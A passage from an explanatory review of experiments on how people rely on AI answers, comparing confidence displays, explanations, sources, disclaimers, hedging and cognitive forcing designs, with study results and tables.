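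Half of the participants saw the AI's confidence, expressed as how often it was right about similar people (for example, "correct 8 times out of 10"). They chose the AI's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, and seemed to choose it slightly less often when its confidence was below 60%. The other half, who were not shown the AI's confidence, chose its prediction about equally often at every confidence level. Yet the two groups' final predictions did not differ significantly in accuracy.

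The likely reason is that the AI was more accurate than participants at every level of its confidence, though by less when its confidence was low. On average, the AI was right 75% of the time and participants 65%. When the AI's confidence was high, people mostly agreed with it already, so trusting it more changed few answers. Zhang and colleagues also told some participants that the AI had no information on whether the person in each question was married, which participants could see. Telling them this made no significant difference, perhaps because the AI was nearly as accurate without that information.

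The experiment had nine people in each of its eight versions, so a small gain could have gone unnoticed. But Steyvers and colleagues later found the same pattern with language models. Hedges that matched the model's confidence helped people judge its answers but did not improve their own choices.

People can also do worse than they would by simply accepting every AI answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI was right about 76% of the time, but after seeing its answers they got only 49.8% of questions right. After they saw explanations, their accuracy was 48.8%, although they had become more confident by then. Each extra point of confidence in their first answer lowered the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42%.

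### Matching the display to the reader's own confidence

When the best decision depends on both the AI's confidence and the reader's, the two must be compatible. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proved that a calibrated display does not guarantee this. In some situations, a rational person who trusts the AI more whenever its confidence is higher will never reach the best policy.

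In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) had 703 people play a card game with an AI's help. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random would be red or black. They then saw the AI's probability of red and could revise their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated, but the researchers biased which cards some players saw.

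In the misaligned version, players saw too many red cards from piles with less red than the AI's figure, and too many black cards from piles with more. Suppose the AI shows 60% for red, and half the piles at that level are 45% red while the other half are 75% red. A player who sees mostly red cards is usually facing a 45% pile, so black is the better guess even though the cards and the AI's figure both favor red.

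The researchers measured such reversals by the maximum alignment error,

$$\text{MAE} = \max_{h \le h',\; a \le a'} \bigl[P(\text{red} \mid a, h) - P(\text{red} \mid a', h')\bigr]$$

where $a$ is the AI's confidence in red and $h$ the player's. It is zero if the chance of red never falls when both are more confident. The error was 0.20 in the misaligned version and 0.06 when players saw an unbiased selection of cards. Players who had first guessed the less likely colour ended on the likelier one at least 15 percentage points more often in the better-aligned versions.

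Part of that difference may come from the misleading cards themselves. A better-controlled test kept the cards biased and adjusted the AI's figures using data on how confident earlier players had been. This lowered the error to 0.12 but improved final guesses by only about two points. To make such an adjustment, a chatbot would also have to find out how sure each reader is. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfect alignment makes the best policy easier to learn, which is a theoretical reason to try.

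### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Most readers of AI answers see an explanation and some links rather than a confidence percentage. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured the effect of each. They gave 308 people in the United States eight two-choice questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot study knew the answers. Each participant saw four right and four wrong answers from a fictional AI called Theta, with an explanation, three sources, both or neither. Participants could open the sources but not search the web.

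| What came with the answer | Participants correct when the AI was right | Participants correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped people tell right AI answers from wrong ones, but also made them more confident in their final answers, even when the AI was wrong and most of them had followed it.

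The best version depends on how accurate the AI is. If people responded to each kind of answer at the rates in the table, they would get more questions right with sources alone when the AI is right less than about 57% of the time, and with sources plus an explanation when it is right more often. Current chatbots are right well over 57% of the time on most everyday questions, so removing explanations to prevent overreliance would probably lead people to fewer right answers overall.

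Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source, and 45 did so on all four questions that had them. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click and 19.5% when there were no sources. Participants took 2.11 minutes to answer when they clicked and 1.08 minutes when they didn't. They chose whether to click, so more careful people may account for some of the difference. Even among those who clicked, nearly two-thirds kept the AI's wrong answer, although the sources were real and mostly accurate.

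Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil said yes, then gave its population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, which is about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory wrong answers and 83.3% of the consistent ones. Only three of the 12 questions had a self-contradictory explanation, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. Still, people usually accepted the self-contradictory answers, even though they could have rejected them using the information in front of them.

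### Disclaimers, highlights and withheld answers

Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson compared ways of making people more careful with a chatbot's advice in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. They randomly assigned 400 people to ordinary advice from GPT-4o or to one of three altered versions. One added a reminder to verify the information, and another shaded words that the model had given a low probability. The third, called the implicit answer, gave reasons for an option without naming it, so people had to work out which option the reasons supported.

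Both before and after receiving advice, every participant answered two law-school reasoning questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. On the reasoning questions, the advice was equally likely to be right or wrong. The table covers cases where the advice contradicted the participant's first answer.

| Version of the advice | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
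| Ordinary | 66% | 44% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| With doubtful words shaded | 52% | 62% |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 63% |

Shading and implicit answers made people significantly better at rejecting wrong advice, but also seemed to make them follow correct advice less. People who saw the disclaimer were better at judging when to follow the advice (p = 0.04), but this may be due to chance, because it was one of many comparisons and did not recur on the bean estimates. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between ordinary advice and any altered version.

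Unlike the participants in the income experiment, these people were often right on questions the AI got wrong. They answered correctly 36.0% of the time at first and 46.1% after the AI's advice. That was slightly worse than the roughly 50% they would have reached by always following the AI. If they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's, they would have reached 62.1%.

People's confidence did not help identify their mistakes. On the reasoning questions, it rose more after they wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than after they chose correctly. On the bean estimates, people spent nearly twice as long on the implicit answer, relative to their first attempt, as on ordinary advice.

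### Judging answers to problems one cannot solve

Many people ask a chatbot because they can't work out the answer themselves. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recreated this situation with problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam and participants who had graduated from high school. These participants know some mathematics, physics and chemistry but would rarely be able to solve such problems.

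Each of 125 participants judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, of which four were right. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the other four came at random from a larger set. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five versions:

- the answer alone
- the answer and the model's full written reasoning
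- the answer and a summary of that reasoning, as several commercial chatbots show
- the answer and an argument that it was right, written afterwards by another model
- the answer and arguments both for and against it, also written afterwards

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all answers accepted}}$$

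| Version | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The table only partly supports this. Every kind of explanation lowered false trust compared with showing the answer alone. Showing the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points without changing acceptance of wrong ones, so it also helped people tell them apart. People were, however, least likely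 to accept wrong answers when shown two-sided arguments.

All these differences are uncertain because each version has only about 200 judgements, so chance alone could easily produce a five-point gap in the last column. The experiment gives stronger evidence that none of these explanations helps much, since the best versions reached 60% and guessing would give 50%.

Results also varied with how well people knew the problem. Among those who thought they might solve it given time, 64.0% of judgements were correct with two-sided arguments, compared with 47.4% with the answer alone. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, 61.5% were correct with two-sided arguments and 80.0% with the answer alone. Few judgements can have come from this second group, but the reversal is plausible. In the published example, the AI had solved an integral correctly, and the case against its answer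 listed mistakes that someone might have made. Such a list could make a person who already knows the answer doubt it.

When participants said the full reasoning had helped them see how the model reached its answer, they accepted more answers but judged them less accurately. They accepted 86.7% of answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they said it hadn't helped.

No version had a confidence score. People who can't solve a problem or look up the answer depend entirely on the display, so a score that distinguished well between right and wrong answers might have helped them more than any of these explanations.

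### Checking in everyday conversations

In real conversations, hedging is only weakly linked to whether people question an answer. Biswas and Lin compared replies with and without uncertain language, adjusting for topic, length, model and position in the conversation. When replies contained uncertain language, the ratio of checking to accepting was 1.10 times as high, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 1.04 times as high. If 10 users asked for evidence for every 100 who accepted a plain reply, about 11 would ask for every 100 who accepted a hedged one.

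The hedges may not have caused even this small difference, because models may hedge more on difficult questions, where people would question the answers more anyway. The difference could also be understated, because users who left the chat to search would count as accepting the reply. When a reply suggested that users verify something, the corresponding ratios were still modest, at 1.23 and 1.24.

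The topic, purpose and position of an exchange predicted the user's response somewhat better than features of the reply did, but both were weak predictors (AUCs of 0.592 and 0.551). In exchanges about technical help, users asked for evidence more often and directly challenged the reply less often when it used uncertain language.

Users questioned answers much more in some conversations than in others. They questioned 28.7% of relevant answers overall, but at least 70.6% in the most sceptical tenth of longer conversations. Technical conversations were in that tenth more often than writing ones (14.0% against 5.2%). Clicks were similarly uneven in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. A display may therefore do little for people who never check answers or for those who already always do.

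In surveys, people say they check answers when the stakes are high. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. About 11% volunteered that they adjusted their trust to the situation, and one would trust an answer completely "if it's ok to be wrong". The paper also cites a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking it. Nearly everyone in the survey by Augenstein and colleagues reported some checking, but someone who checks occasionally could truthfully report both checking and relying on unchecked output.

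Displays can affect which answers people check as well as how much they check. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, a diagram that scored each step reduced checking overall. With a single score for the whole answer, people checked wrong answers more than right ones, as a confidence display should lead them to do, but they were no more accurate as a result.

### Making people think before they accept

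If people don't check answers on their own, an interface can require some effort from them. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing functions, and they come from medicine and aviation, where checklists interrupt quick judgements. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared them with ordinary displays. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly on 75% of the questions.

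Two of the displays showed the AI's suggestion and explanation at once, and one of these added a confidence percentage when the AI was unsure. Three forcing designs made people answer before they saw the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to see it. A further group had no AI. The results for the 199 participants cover only the choice of ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
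|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing significantly reduced overreliance, but people with the AI still did much worse on those questions than people without it. The percentage made no significant difference compared with the plain explanation, and the three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

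Overall accuracy barely changed because people also benefited less from good suggestions. Judging from the averages, accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. If people responded the same way to a more accurate AI, forcing would reduce overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 79% of the time. Above that point, forcing would make sense mainly where following a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

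Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its interface by user ratings could therefore pick one that leads users to miss more errors. Among people who enjoy demanding thinking, forcing raised the rate of getting both the ingredient and its substitute right from 2% to 11% when the AI was wrong. The increase for other people, from 3% to 6%, was not significant, although both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient.

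Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. It also cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. Making answers easier to check may reduce overreliance even when demanding more thought does not. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much interruption can increase mental load and worsen performance.

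Some experiments, including those on income prediction and chatbot advice, ask participants for a first answer, which is already a mild forcing measure. Bo and colleagues point out that many people will skip this step in ordinary use, so overreliance could be worse there than these experiments suggest.

An interface could limit this burden by requiring effort only when confidence is low, which none of these experiments tested. In the example at the start of this section, it would require a search for the 40 answers marked 65% but not for the other 60, six of which are wrong. If a model states 98% confidence in nearly everything, the interface would almost never require a search.
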